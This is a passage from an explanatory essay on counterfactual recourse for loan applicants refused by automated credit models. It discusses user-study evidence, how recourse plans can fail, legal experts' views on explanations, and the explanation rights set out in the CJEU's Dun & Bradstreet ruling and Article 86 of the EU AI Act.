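That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 32 of the 369 cases, those in which both plans were acceptable to the participant. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also designed the model using the same study and warn that it may fit those data too closely. The abstract also reports 64% for the usual measure, but that figure comes from the pilot, which had different people and pairs. The 80% is better evidence for personal weights, because it is based on far more choices and the weights came from an earlier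 interview.

Nobody in the study had to carry out a plan, and someone who tells an interviewer she would rather work extra shifts may change her mind after three months of them. Still, the results suggest that a system needs to infer only the trade-offs people would make within their limits, since people can state the limits directly, as Choudhury and colleagues point out.

### Plans that work on paper

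A plan can suit the applicant and still fail, for example when changing one feature also changes another. Suppose the better-paid job is in another town, and she borrows €4,000 for a car to get there. With an income of 4 and a debt of 2.4, she scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2.4 = 0.8, and the lender refuses her again. To be approved, she would have needed €16,000 more income instead of €10,000.

PEAR would miss this, because it lets one action make another easier or harder but assumes that each action changes only the feature it is aimed at. De Toni and colleagues chose this design because people can say whether a degree would make a raise easier to get, whereas predicting what a degree does to someone's income takes causal knowledge that is hard to get. When they deliberately corrupted the assumed links between the effort different actions take, plans required at most about 20% more effort. That is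 reassuring about those links, but the test didn't cover links between the features themselves. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test those either, since they drew each feature of their imaginary applicants independently.

The lender may also change its model while she is still saving. The easiest plan brings her to exactly the required 2 points, so any tightening would make it fail. If the threshold rises to 2.5, she needs another €2,500 of income. The system could build in a margin, but she would have to do extra work to reach it. Or the lender could promise to honour the old terms for a year, which would shift the risk to the lender, who controls the model.

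Lenders worry that people will game the system. Two truthful counterfactuals can reveal the whole rule to anyone who knows that it is a weighted sum of income and debt. For example, an income of 4 with a debt of 2 and an income of 3 with a debt of 1.33 both score 2, and the straight line through those two points gives every other combination that just gets approval. An applicant could then use an unrecorded loan from her brother to reduce her recorded debt to the required level on the day she applies. But she could also do that after hearing a single counterfactual, so checking for hidden debts would protect the lender better than withholding advice from everybody.

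Even an honest plan that gets the loan can be bad for the person who follows it. Suppose the nurse works extra shifts for six months, shows the lender her higher income and gets a five-year loan. Then she can't keep up the shifts and falls behind on the payments. Her higher income was a poor sign that she could repay, because it was unlikely to last. The plan was the easiest way to get approval, but she presumably wanted a loan she could repay. A cost function that covers only the time up to approval ignores whether she can keep up the payments.

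### Grounds for an objection

Recourse requires the applicant to change, on the assumption that the decision is correct. The applicant in the earlier example had already paid off €8,000 that the lender hadn't recorded. If she followed a plan to earn €10,000 more, she would be working for a loan she already qualifies for. To contest the decision, she needs to see the debt figure the lender used. If she suspects that the lender misapplied its own rule, she needs the rule as well. If she objects to the use of postcodes, she needs to know that the model uses them and what the lender's reason is. In every case she also needs access to someone who can change the decision.

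In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts how well common explanations meet such needs under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and read explanations of why a model had refused credit to a customer.

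The experts found counterfactuals more useful for advising the customer than for checking the bank's decision. A small majority thought they would help her contest the refusal, but the experts generally considered them inadequate for verifying that it was lawful and fair. One called them "great to make a customer happy", since she could improve her figures and reapply, but found them no help in assessing discrimination. Another noted that they let her check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. The experts were evenly divided on whether SHAP's explanation of a single decision would help her contest it, and they thought it clearly inadequate for checking lawfulness. Some had trouble understanding the explanations.

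In two of the six interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification that would tell the customer why the bank decides as it does, as well as how. One said that these explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make. Their position is close to the philosophers' demand for normative reasons. But one comment was that explanations are meant for understanding causes, not for establishing lawfulness. Another was that a lawyer would care mainly about an efficient procedure, however well anyone understood the rules.

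The study had few participants, mostly academics from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show what lawyers in general think. State and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked leading questions and assumed the bank was truthful, whereas critics of post-hoc explanation worry most that the explainer may not be. But the main complaint holds regardless of how many participants made it. A counterfactual contains no reason why income or debt should matter, so nobody can use it alone to judge whether they should. State and colleagues recommend adding the reasons behind the decision, and suggest layered explanations, with more detail for those who ask, and perhaps some interaction.

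### What European law requires

Where the law allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 22 of the GDPR generally entitles the person affected to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that was open to interpretation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile telephone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that the explanation must enable her to understand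 and challenge the decision.

The judgment requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the profile that the company reported to the customer differs from the one it used, it has to explain the one it used. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the actual decision process, so a lender that decides by postcode can't give debt as the reason.

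The Court also came close to recommending counterfactuals. It said it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to inform an authority or a court instead of leaving that part out, and the authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

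Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring. It therefore seems to apply when a loan officer decides with a model's help, as well as when a refusal is fully automated. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

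The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and Article 86 applies from that date. But an amendment passed in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed. It is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it in the meantime. She could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and the lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

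If a private organisation uses a high-risk system from before the postponed date, the amended Act covers that use only if the system's design later changes significantly. On its face, this would let a lender avoid Article 86 by leaving an old scoring model unchanged.

Observers disagree about how much Article 86 will add. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that its practical effect will be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The paragraph that grants the right doesn't mention challenging a decision, so BEUC is asking for something closer to the Court's standard under the GDPR.

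Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires an interactive explanation. The GDPR's right to put one's view to a human comes closest, but it concerns the decision, not how the lender explains it. The explanation must be about the applicant's own case, and she must be able to understand it. Neither rule obliges the lender to ask what she is trying to achieve or how hard each change would be for her. A clear and truthful letter could satisfy both even if it told the nurse, who has no savings, to pay off €6,700.
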